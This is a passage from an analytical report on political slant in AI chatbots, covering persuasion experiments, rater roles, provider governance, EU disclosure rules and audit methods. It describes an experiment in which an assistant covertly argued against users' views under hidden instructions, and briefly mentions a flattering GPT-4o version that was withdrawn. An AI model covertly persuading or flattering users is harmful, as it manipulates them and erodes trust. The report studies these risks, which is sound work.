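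Other experiments give a mixed picture of how long the effects last and what people do as a result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effect of an AI conversation fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh, when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. That is well below what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers asked people to sign real petitions. A persuasive conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

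In all these studies, researchers chose a subject and recruited people to discuss it. Most people open a chatbot for help with an email or a recipe, and politics may never come up.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built an AI assistant that ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a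 single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. They also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

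One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and a brief aside during a chat about household budgets is probably easy to ignore.

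Velez and colleagues provide the best evidence against the fear that a company could secretly sway an electorate. Their results are less informative about an ordinary political lean. A model that leans left or right shows it when a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, without needing an opening to bring up the subject. That exchange is closer to the open conversation, though a mild lean should be much less forceful than an instruction to persuade. A general lean would also affect answers about wages, policing and immigration for years, while the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks.

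Changing someone's mind is not necessarily harmful. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking to a chatbot had changed their views on American political issues. The changes correlated with those from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens discusses an issue using balanced materials. Some of a chatbot's influence may therefore move people toward what they would conclude after a good discussion. However, the polls brought the parties' views closer together, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbots did.

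### How many voters ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections.

The 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information number more than 20 million. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of this group looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots had recommended candidates and given wrong facts about voting.

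An earlier survey by the polling firm Change Research, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to see AI-written summaries in Google's search results, perhaps without thinking of themselves as chatbot users.

As a rough calculation, suppose all of Pew's 8% used the same slanted chatbot and it changed their votes by 21 points, as the open conversation did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Support for a policy among all adults would move by 0.08 × 21, or 1.7 points. If only a seventh of the effect remained by polling day, the shift would be about 0.24 points. A hidden slant that reached all chatbot users, half the adult population, and moved their votes by 1 point would shift the total by 0.5 points. All three figures assume that everyone uses one chatbot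 and that it pushes everyone the same way, so the real effect is probably smaller and could decide few referendums other than very close ones.

If providers influence public debate, they probably do so mostly through answers to people who want to understand issues such as rent control or wages and aren't thinking about a vote, so elections may be the wrong place to look for that influence. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of them, and requests for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. Politics, public policy or social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%, about 11 times as many as elections or voting.

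### What raters are supposed to be doing

A provider might reply that it did not choose its model's political answers alone, because many people gave the feedback used to train the model. Coyne offers a way to assess that reply by distinguishing three roles that raters can have.

In the first role, which he calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. In the second, evidence, raters tell the designers something the designers do not know, such as whether a claim is true or whether the public would find it offensive. In the third, authority, raters have a right to decide because they represent the wider population.

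The roles require different procedures. The table splits evidence in two, as Coyne does, because facts and public opinion need different raters.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask about an answer on the minimum wage | How to combine the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to agree with the designers | "Does this fit company policy?" | One verdict, with disagreement treated as error |
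| Evidence about facts | Experts, such as labour economists | "Given what you know, is this claim about jobs true?" | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public well | "Would most people find this fair?" | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the chatbot be allowed to say this?" | A fair voting rule, which needs its own justification |

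Authority is the least familiar of these. An economist's opinion on jobs counts because of what she knows, and the designers can reject it if they have better evidence. A panel with authority would be more like a small legislature. If it voted 60 to 40 that a chatbot should not take sides on the minimum wage, the designers would have a reason to follow the decision even if they thought it was wrong, much as people have a reason to obey a law they voted against.

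Coyne doubts that one rater working alone could have this kind of authority. He argues that for a panel of raters to have it, the panel must represent the population, and the company probably has to agree to let it decide. Even then, the panel's discretion can still have limits.

A company cannot treat the same panel as both an extension of its designers' judgement and an authority, because a panel has authority only if it is independent of the designers. Suppose the company wants its chatbot to take sides on wages, and 60 of the 100 panel members disagree with its model answers. If it drops 30 of them, the remaining members will vote 40 to 30 for taking sides, but only because the company removed opponents. Coaching the members with worked examples or overruling their votes would cause the same problem less visibly. OpenAI did nothing wrong by this standard when it screened labellers for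 InstructGPT, because it was open about whose preferences it was using.

Authority and evidence are easier to combine. In Coyne's example, people may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because jurors are often right and because the court chose them at random.

A company can describe its raters as having one role while using them in another. Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering", adapting the existing term "agency laundering". For example, a provider could say that people preferred its chatbot's answers, which sounds like the result of a poll. But if the provider chose those people for agreeing with its staff, told them what to reward and discarded their disagreements, the preferences were largely its own. The raters would seem to share the blame for a slanted answer, even though the company kept nearly all the control. Coyne doesn't accuse any particular company of doing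 this.

A method designed to share power can still leave most of it with the company. In "jury learning", which Coyne classes under authority, a system learns to predict how each rater would judge something. Whoever runs the system then chooses which groups sit on the simulated jury, and in what proportions. A company that could fill the jury with either trade unionists or restaurant owners would therefore still be deciding how its chatbot talks about wages.

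Coyne recommends different roles for different tasks. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds formal or excited, and experts should judge medical doses. On political controversies, he favours authority. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input.

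This example is awkward because a representative panel could vote to withhold a well-established fact from people who ask for it. His argument is more convincing on whether the minimum wage should rise, which no expert could settle. Critics of extension also tend to overlook the advantage that the company is clearly responsible for the result if raters only apply its judgement. A panel with real authority would share the blame among people whom users could neither identify nor dismiss.

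No large provider appears to have given its raters authority in Coyne's sense. That leaves the people who can overrule the company itself.

### Who can overrule a provider

Anthropic described its chain of control in unusual detail when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

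The founders' power comes from a special share rather than from owning most of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% of it in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). The special share has no economic value, and the company cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, so outside investors could decide something mainly when the founders seriously disagree.

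However, the founders do not control the board, because another special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors. At the time of the filing, the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are serious people with some independence from the founders, but the public did not elect them. Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest commercial partners, hold mostly non-voting shares.

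*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) concludes that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription would give people much control over Claude's rules. That seems correct, but a conventional share structure would hardly change it. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't vote on how a chatbot should discuss the minimum wage, and most would probably care more about profits if they did.

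OpenAI has a different structure with a similar result. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the board of the company that runs ChatGPT. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, reviewed the change and obtained commitments from OpenAI before allowing it. Unlike Anthropic's trust, this arrangement gives elected officials some influence over the company. But the attorneys general were concerned with safety and the foundation's charitable purpose, not with how ChatGPT treats political questions.

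OpenAI's history also shows that formal power can differ from actual power. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days after most employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but employees and investors had more power than the company's documents suggested. They used that power to influence who ran the company, not its model's politics.

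Customers can sometimes force a change by complaining together about an obvious problem, as when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. A mild political slant in a model's answers about wages is unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

Courts can demand documents, hear witnesses and award damages, so they fully meet Bovens's definition of accountability, but only when someone has a legal claim. A false statement about a person may break the law, but a one-sided answer about the minimum wage normally doesn't. In April 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. He had a real grievance, but the settlement gave him a chance to influence the chatbot's politics that other members of the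 public don't have.

The managers of these companies therefore answer to a board, which can question them about a behaviour specification and dismiss them if it dislikes the explanation. But the board acts for the company's owners or its stated mission, and the voters who read the chatbot's answers can't require the board to question the managers.

### The newspaper comparison

Newspaper editors choose which stories lead and may endorse candidates, though no voter authorised them to do either. Democracies protect this freedom because journalists who needed permission to publish could hardly criticise the people who granted it. Newspaper ownership can also be as concentrated as Anthropic's. At the New York Times, one of the companies in Lichtenberg's comparison, one family elects most of the directors through a separate class of shares. The evidence on persuasion also supports the comparison,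 since Velez and colleagues found that the hidden slant they tested had about as much effect as campaign advertisements, which are partisan, private and legal.

This objection defeats any demand that providers obtain a mandate before their models discuss politics. It is less effective against a demand for accountability, because newspapers already accept a fair amount of it. Readers all see the same article, usually with the reporter's name on it. Rival papers can criticise it, and the paper may have to print a correction. A chatbot gives each user a private, unsigned answer, and its provider often advertises it as objective. A newspaper that printed a different editorial for every reader and claimed to have no opinions would also face demands for accountability.

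A provider that wants the freedom of an editor also has to accept responsibility for its model's answers. It can't reasonably tell a court that those answers are its own speech and then tell critics that they merely reflect human feedback. Coyne accepts that companies have property rights in their models and perhaps a free speech interest. He treats this as a reason to use raters for extension, the role in which the company keeps full responsibility.

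### Leaving for another chatbot

Supporters of the market can point out that nobody has to use ChatGPT. A dissatisfied user can open Claude, Gemini or Grok within a minute, run an open model at home, or tell the chatbot to argue from a conservative or socialist point of view. Building a chatbot with a declared slant isn't difficult either. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) made left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from the same OpenAI model by giving it different instructions and restricting which news sites it could search. If companies lose customers whenever they slant their models, they face a consequence even if no public body defines neutrality.

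The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides some evidence for this. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations in each case. Velez and colleagues reasonably conclude that secret persuasion has a commercial cost.

The drop was small, though, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. People said they were less inclined to continue, but they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. They were paid to use the assistant, so these results may underestimate how many would otherwise have left. On the other hand, this assistant was arguing with them, and a chatbot with a mild lean that matched their own views would give them little reason to leave.

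Users are also poor judges of when they should switch. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised their chatbot's bias were swayed about as much as those who did not. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT defended positions that most academic economists share, so warnings about its bias made people less receptive to the expert consensus. A user who leaves a chatbot because it seems biased may therefore be avoiding either a real slant or an unwelcome fact.

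Competition can protect customers by letting them switch chatbots, but switching doesn't help people who never use one. If a slanted answer changes how others vote on the minimum wage, a non-user's pay may change too. The argument for an accountability gap therefore concerns everyone who has to live with the results of public debate.

### The danger of a political overseer

Any body with the power to make a provider change its model's political answers would be a target for political control. A government could appoint its allies to that body and then order chatbots to call its wage policy a success. China's rules and the GSA's early plan for secret tests make this a realistic worry. People who worry about a few executives influencing public debate have more reason to worry about a few officials who can also send the police. On this view, an accountability gap is worth accepting to keep the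 state away from political speech.

This is a good reason to oppose government control over what models say. But an oversight body can hold a company to account without deciding what its models say. For example, it could ask why the company changed its rating instructions, or whether the model follows the company's published rules, and still let the company set those rules.

Bovens's definition of accountability includes consequences, and officials who can penalise a provider for a badly explained answer can use that power to punish an answer they dislike. This objection grows stronger as the penalties become more serious. A critic could want providers to explain themselves in public and, without contradiction, still refuse to let any official fine them for a political opinion.

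Operating without an open process can also carry a risk. Governments have already put pressure on providers through contracts, demands for documents and public criticism. A company with no public procedure for deciding political questions may find it easier to give in quietly, because nobody outside would know what its rules had been.

### If no answer is neutral

The complaint that companies slant their models can seem empty if every answer on the minimum wage favours someone. A citizens' panel would slant them too, towards whatever its majority preferred. The choice would then be between the company's slant and someone else's, and the company at least knows how the model works and has a commercial reason not to offend half its customers.

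This misunderstands the critics' demand. Whether an answer is neutral is a separate question from whether anyone had the right to choose it. If there were one correct way to discuss the minimum wage, a company could hire experts to find it and would not need anyone's permission. Coyne considers evidence the wrong role for raters in such cases because reasonable people continue to disagree and there is no agreed standard to settle the matter. Somebody still has to choose an answer, so it matters who does. Parliaments don't set neutral minimum wages either, but people who lose the vote can hear the reasons for the decision and try to reverse it at the next election.

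The objection does expose a practical problem with replacing the company's judgement with the public's, because someone must choose which country's public should decide. Swedes and Americans disagree about where the political centre is, and many of them use the same models. A representative panel of Americans would have no more authority over what a chatbot tells Swedish voters than OpenAI's staff have now. Each country could have its own panel, but a Swedish majority might then want its chatbot to treat as settled an issue that Americans still dispute, and the provider would have to decide how far to allow that.

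## What disclosure and outside audits could reveal

Whoever ought to decide how a chatbot discusses the minimum wage, people outside the company can only question a decision they know about.

### What an outsider would need

To trace a slanted answer back to its cause, an outsider would need most of the following.

| Information | What it would reveal | Who publishes it now | Main cost of publishing it |
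|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the rater pool | Whether raters lean to one side or mostly live in one country | OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022; apparently no large provider does for current models | Raters' privacy |
| Rating instructions, with dated changes | What the company told raters to reward, and since when | No large provider in full; reporters obtained xAI's and Apple's | Trade secrets |
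| Rule for combining judgements | Whether minority views survive | Some older research papers | Very little |
| Access to the reward model | Which political features raise an answer's score | Makers of some open models | Trade secrets, since a rival could train its own model against it |
| System prompts | Instructions added after training | Anthropic and xAI, for some products | Users can get around safety rules more easily |
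| Test results with their prompts | Whether outsiders get the same result | Anthropic; OpenAI only in part | Companies can train their models to pass |

Privacy is a problem when the pool of raters is small. About 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early data, so a statement that 5% of them were conservative would have described one person. Providers could publish percentages for broad groups and leave out any group with fewer than ten members. They would still have to ask raters about their politics, and some would reasonably refuse to answer.

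Rating instructions contain know-how that a competitor could copy. But the rules on contested political topics are probably a small part of a long document and have little commercial value, so a provider could publish only those. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full text, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single word. If the provider published a new dated fingerprint after each edit, outsiders could see that the instructions had changed without seeing how. If a copy leaked, anyone could check it against the fingerprint to see whether it was genuine. No provider appears to do this.

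System prompts are the easiest item to publish, yet only two of the eight companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) published theirs. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its apps but leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In November 2025, xAI's public collection included text that the company adds to developers' requests. Convovo's researchers could not read this kind of text in their election test a year later.

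Vendors could not have checked the secret benchmarks in the GSA's first draft. Testers can avoid that problem by publishing each set of prompts only after using it, then writing new ones for the next round.

### Documentation under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this sort of disclosure. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

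Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to post-training as well as pre-training, so it covers data from raters. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission chose not to make companies reveal exactly how they curate data and train their models.

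OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains almost no information about raters. In an entry for other sources of data, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks". The summary mentions experienced professionals who produced examples of office work, but it doesn't identify who rated answers or what instructions those raters followed.

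Two other entries are more useful. OpenAI says it may train on people's ChatGPT conversations if their privacy settings allow it, and that it used text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A political lean in those models could therefore have passed into GPT-6 Astra without any new rater choosing it.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* covers the 80 summaries the group found and lists 46 models that seem to need one but have none. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and recent Claude models did about as badly. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops open models, received an A and an A+ for one of its summaries, so the template evidently allows much more detail than the largest companies provide.

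Providers must also keep technical documentation, most of which they don't have to publish. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduces a form for this documentation that includes the "methods and resources used to annotate data". That could cover how a company uses raters, but it does not clearly include the instructions raters receive. The recommended length is 300 words, which must also cover how the provider obtained and selected its data and generated any synthetic data.

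Providers have to update the form when something relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office sees this part of the form only if it asks, and has to keep it confidential. It can demand further information it needs for its work, which might include rating instructions. Chinese inspectors have an explicit right to an explanation of labelling rules, whereas European officials would first need a reason to ask.

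Campaigners have proposed more disclosure. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) would have required providers that use crowdworkers to describe how they recruited them and "the specific task they were given". The final template omits this requirement. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute welcomes the item on annotation but also wants the names of the organisations that do the work.

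Makers of the most powerful models have extra duties, which they can meet by following the code of practice. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits them to giving the AI Office a Model Report. The report must contain the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise them, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter that includes this commitment.

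Rating instructions are not on the list, and political rules may not be covered either. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that companies need to report only intended behaviour that could significantly affect "systemic risks", such as loss of control over a model. One of his examples is Grok's instruction to take a "non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demands a partisan answer, which could reduce the risk of manipulation. By that reasoning, companies would have to report a general rule on neutrality, but probably not a rule about which wage study to mention first.

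Chan also thinks providers must submit the system prompts for all their own products. The AI Office could then compare these with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the chatbots. Regulators would gain access to OpenAI's and Google's prompts, which neither company had published by March 2026, but the public would not.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and sets stricter duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

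OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including those to elections. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the company will also face independent audits every year. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web, but it answers many questions about the minimum wage without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This seems right, since the risk to an election hardly depends on whether the chatbot searched before answering, but the Commission has not yet decided.

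The DSA also gives researchers rights that the AI Act does not. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group can collect the service's public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm news sites. A researcher could also request OpenAI's rating instructions on the grounds that they affect public debate. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a request would succeed, and OpenAI could object that the instructions are trade secrets.

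Other chatbots may come under the DSA through services that contain them. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source who contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is part of a social network. X already has the stricter duties, so its owner may have to assess Grok's effects on X. That assessment would not necessarily cover Grok's separate app.

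### Testing answers from outside

Anyone can test a chatbot without the provider's permission. A thorough matched-prompt test would have five steps.

1. Write pairs of requests that set the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it. Add open questions that don't ask the model to take a side.
2. Record the model version, date, language and settings, and whether the test uses the app or the API.
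3. Put each request to the model several times.
4. Remove anything that identifies the model, then have people of different political views grade the answers, with an AI judge as a check.
5. Publish the prompts, answers and grading rules.

Researchers have already run tests like this, though rarely with every step. Anthropic used mirrored pairs of prompts and published them, while the Princeton audit tested ChatGPT through ordinary people's accounts. Neither test could show what caused a slant.

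Outsiders can catch an unannounced change to a model only by repeating the same test at short intervals. The Washington Post repeated an academic study a year later but used a different method, so its results can't show how much the models had changed. No outside group appears to run the same political test on the same chatbots every week.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose a share $p_1$ of a chatbot's answers on the minimum wage used to open with job losses, and the share is now $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly this many answers from each period:

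$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the share rises from 30% to 70%, a tester can detect the change with 21 answers from before and 21 from after. If it rises only to 35%, the tester needs about 1,370 from each period. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week could therefore miss a mild slant.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester who checks 100 topics every week would get about five false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. Repeating the test on any topic where the answers seem to have changed would remove most of them. A real change in the answers could still come from new search results rather than the model, so the tester should also run the questions with search turned off.

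### Testing the reward model from inside

An auditor with access to the reward model could see which qualities it rewards without waiting for them to appear in the chatbot's answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited open models this way, though not for politics. They took 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's early human feedback data and had GPT-4 Turbo label each conversation for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then scored the conversations with two versions of a reward model, from before and after it was trained on this dataset.

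Next, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the score:

$$r = a + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{19} x_{19} + e$$

Here $r$ is the score, $a$ is a starting level for each pair, and $e$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Each $x$ is 1 if the conversation has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so $\beta$ is the number of points the feature adds. After the training, $\beta$ rose from −0.85 to 2.09 for harmlessness and fell from 1.40 to 0.81 for eloquence.

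A political audit could add features such as "supports a higher minimum wage" or "opens with job losses". If the first were worth only 0.2 points, the odds of a supportive answer would grow by a factor of more than seven under the amplification formula with a weak penalty ($b$ = 0.1). Comparing scores before and after training would also help separate what the raters added from what the reward model had inherited from its corpus. Fulay and colleagues have tested open reward models with political statements, but there seems to be no published outside audit of the reward model behind a current commercial chatbot.

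Although the AI model that labels the features can misjudge political slant, this method can reveal things that the raters' choices alone would not. In 26% of the pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the conversation that the human rater had rejected, so someone who saw only the raters' choices would have been wrong about what the model had learned in those cases.

A provider could let auditors submit texts to its reward model and receive scores through a restricted connection. The model would be much harder to copy this way than if the provider handed it over.

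### Auditing raters' working conditions

All these methods treat a rater's preferences as stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing whether working conditions change them. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown the effect in raters who compare chatbot answers.

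If a fraction $f$ of ratings comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of choosing a particular answer by $d$, the overall share choosing it rises by $f \times d$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of ratings come from stressed raters and the shift is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the amplification formula with $b$ = 0.1, the chatbot would then give the favoured answer about 77% of the time.

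Companies usually check raters by looking for disagreement, which would miss a change that affected everyone in the same office. Shared conditions also make raters less informative as a group. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group are mildly correlated (0.1). Together they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, which makes the margin of error far too wide to detect a three-point shift.

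The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times with a fixed system prompt and at least five times without one, giving at least 2,000 answers per model. Software then measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests professional help. If the hypothesis is right, models trained on feedback from stressed raters should differ from others mainly on the distressing prompts.

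Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet run even the pilot, which would test three training stages of one open model. The audit could detect the predicted style, but proving that raters' stress caused it would require data on individual raters, which providers keep private. The audit also measures emotional tone rather than politics. A political version might compare how the same raters judge answers on immigration before and after a week of reading hateful posts about migrants.

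### A quiet rewrite

Suppose a large provider has signed the whole code of practice and has a chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA. On 1 February 2027, the provider tells its raters to mark down any answer on the minimum wage that does not open with job losses. It does not announce the change, and on 1 April it releases a model trained on the new ratings. An instruction to open with the gains to low-paid workers would be just as hard to detect.

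| Rule or test | What it would show | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Public training summary | Nothing | Never |
| Documentation for the AI Office | Perhaps a general line about annotation | When the AI Office asks |
| Model Report | Nothing, unless the provider considers the change relevant to systemic risk | Shortly before 1 April |
| DSA risk assessment and audit | An effect on public debate, if someone looks for it | Around January 2028 |
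| Published system prompt | Nothing | Never |
| Mirrored essays | Probably nothing | Never |
| Weekly open questions | A change in the answers, without its cause | Early April |
| Test of the reward model | Higher scores for answers that open with job losses | February or March |
| Dated records of raters' choices | A sudden jump on wage questions | Early February |
| A rater's account | The wording of the instruction | 1 February |

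The legal duties are slow because they are tied to releases and yearly cycles. Under the code, a provider must update its Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. A change to how the model begins its answers about wages would be unlikely to qualify. The provider must also update the reports on its leading models every six months if their capabilities or tendencies have changed, but it could leave out a rule that it considers irrelevant to systemic risk.

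American procurement rules would add little. The vendor disclosures listed in memorandum M-26-04 don't include rating instructions. The GSA's seven-day reporting duty applies only if a change materially increases bias, and the provider would probably deny that it does.

Requesting mirrored essays would not reveal the change, because the new model could still argue well for either side on request. Asking it open questions every week would probably reveal the change soon after release, as long as the minimum wage was among the topics. Apart from a rater coming forward, the quickest ways to detect the change require access to the reward model or the raters' records, and no law discussed here gives outsiders a clear right to either.

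If the provider had put the same sentence in its system prompt instead, the answers would have changed on 1 February, and the results of the next weekly test could have changed too. Anyone could have read the exact wording in the published prompt if the company had kept the page up to date.

### Raters as witnesses

Raters would know about the new instruction first. Reporters learned from internal documents what xAI had told its tutors, months before anyone could have found it by testing Grok's answers. But a contractor may not know which company she is working for, may see only one version of the instructions, and can't tell whether her ratings were ever used to train a finished model.

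Speaking out is also risky. Companies commonly require raters to sign confidentiality agreements, and a vendor can stop sending work to a freelancer it suspects. If several people have the same document, the company would find it harder to identify who shared it, which could protect them.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and freelancers as well as employees, and can override a confidentiality agreement when someone reports a breach of certain EU laws, which now include the AI Act. Under the code of practice, one sign of a healthy company culture is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the code thought existing protections were too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission has since opened.

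A slanted instruction about the minimum wage probably breaks no law and creates no systemic risk as the code defines it, so a rater who reported it might have no protection, even if the public wanted to know. Many raters also live outside the EU.

In the United States, a rater might have a stronger legal position if the provider had lied to a federal agency. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when a contractor defrauds it, and protects contract workers as well as employees from retaliation. Since agencies are supposed to make their neutrality terms "material to eligibility and payment", a false statement about how the company instructs its raters could conceivably support a claim, though no rater appears to have brought one.

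A narrow legal exception to confidentiality rules could let raters show political rating instructions to a regulator or an accredited auditor, even if the instructions are lawful. The company's other secrets would stay confidential, and the auditor could check the document against a published fingerprint. The exception would help less as AI judges take over raters' work, because when a provider rewrites a principle for an AI judge, only the company's own staff have to see it.

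## How the public could contest or share in the decisions

Dated rating instructions and weekly tests could show voters that a provider had changed how its chatbot discusses the minimum wage. Four mechanisms could then let voters challenge the change or take part in the next decision.

| Mechanism | Who takes part | What they decide | Does it bind the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative raters | A paid sample that matches the population | Which of several answers is better | No, the provider writes the instructions and combines the choices |
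| Public drafting of rules | A sample of the public | Principles for the model's behaviour | Not in any trial so far |
| Choice of political defaults | Each user | How the chatbot answers that user | Only by its own promise, and it picks the options |
| Complaints to an independent body | Anyone who objects to an answer, and the body's members | Whether the provider broke a rule | Only if a law or contract makes it |

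### Representative raters

A provider could recruit raters the way a pollster recruits respondents, so that their politics, age and location match the population's. Coyne distinguishes this kind of representative pool from a diverse one. A representative panel of 1,000 American adults might include only a handful of restaurant owners. That is enough to learn what the public thinks of an answer about the minimum wage, but to find out whether the answer misdescribes the effect on small businesses, the provider should recruit a larger proportion of owners than the population contains.

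Volunteers rarely match the population. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance but recruited 2.8 liberals for every conservative. A provider could correct this by counting each conservative's ratings 2.8 times. The loss of precision would be moderate, since the study's 795 liberals and conservatives would provide about as much information as 614 equally weighted people. But weighting doesn't help if the conservatives who join a paid research site think differently from those who don't. Inviting people at random and paying them well would reduce that problem but cost more.

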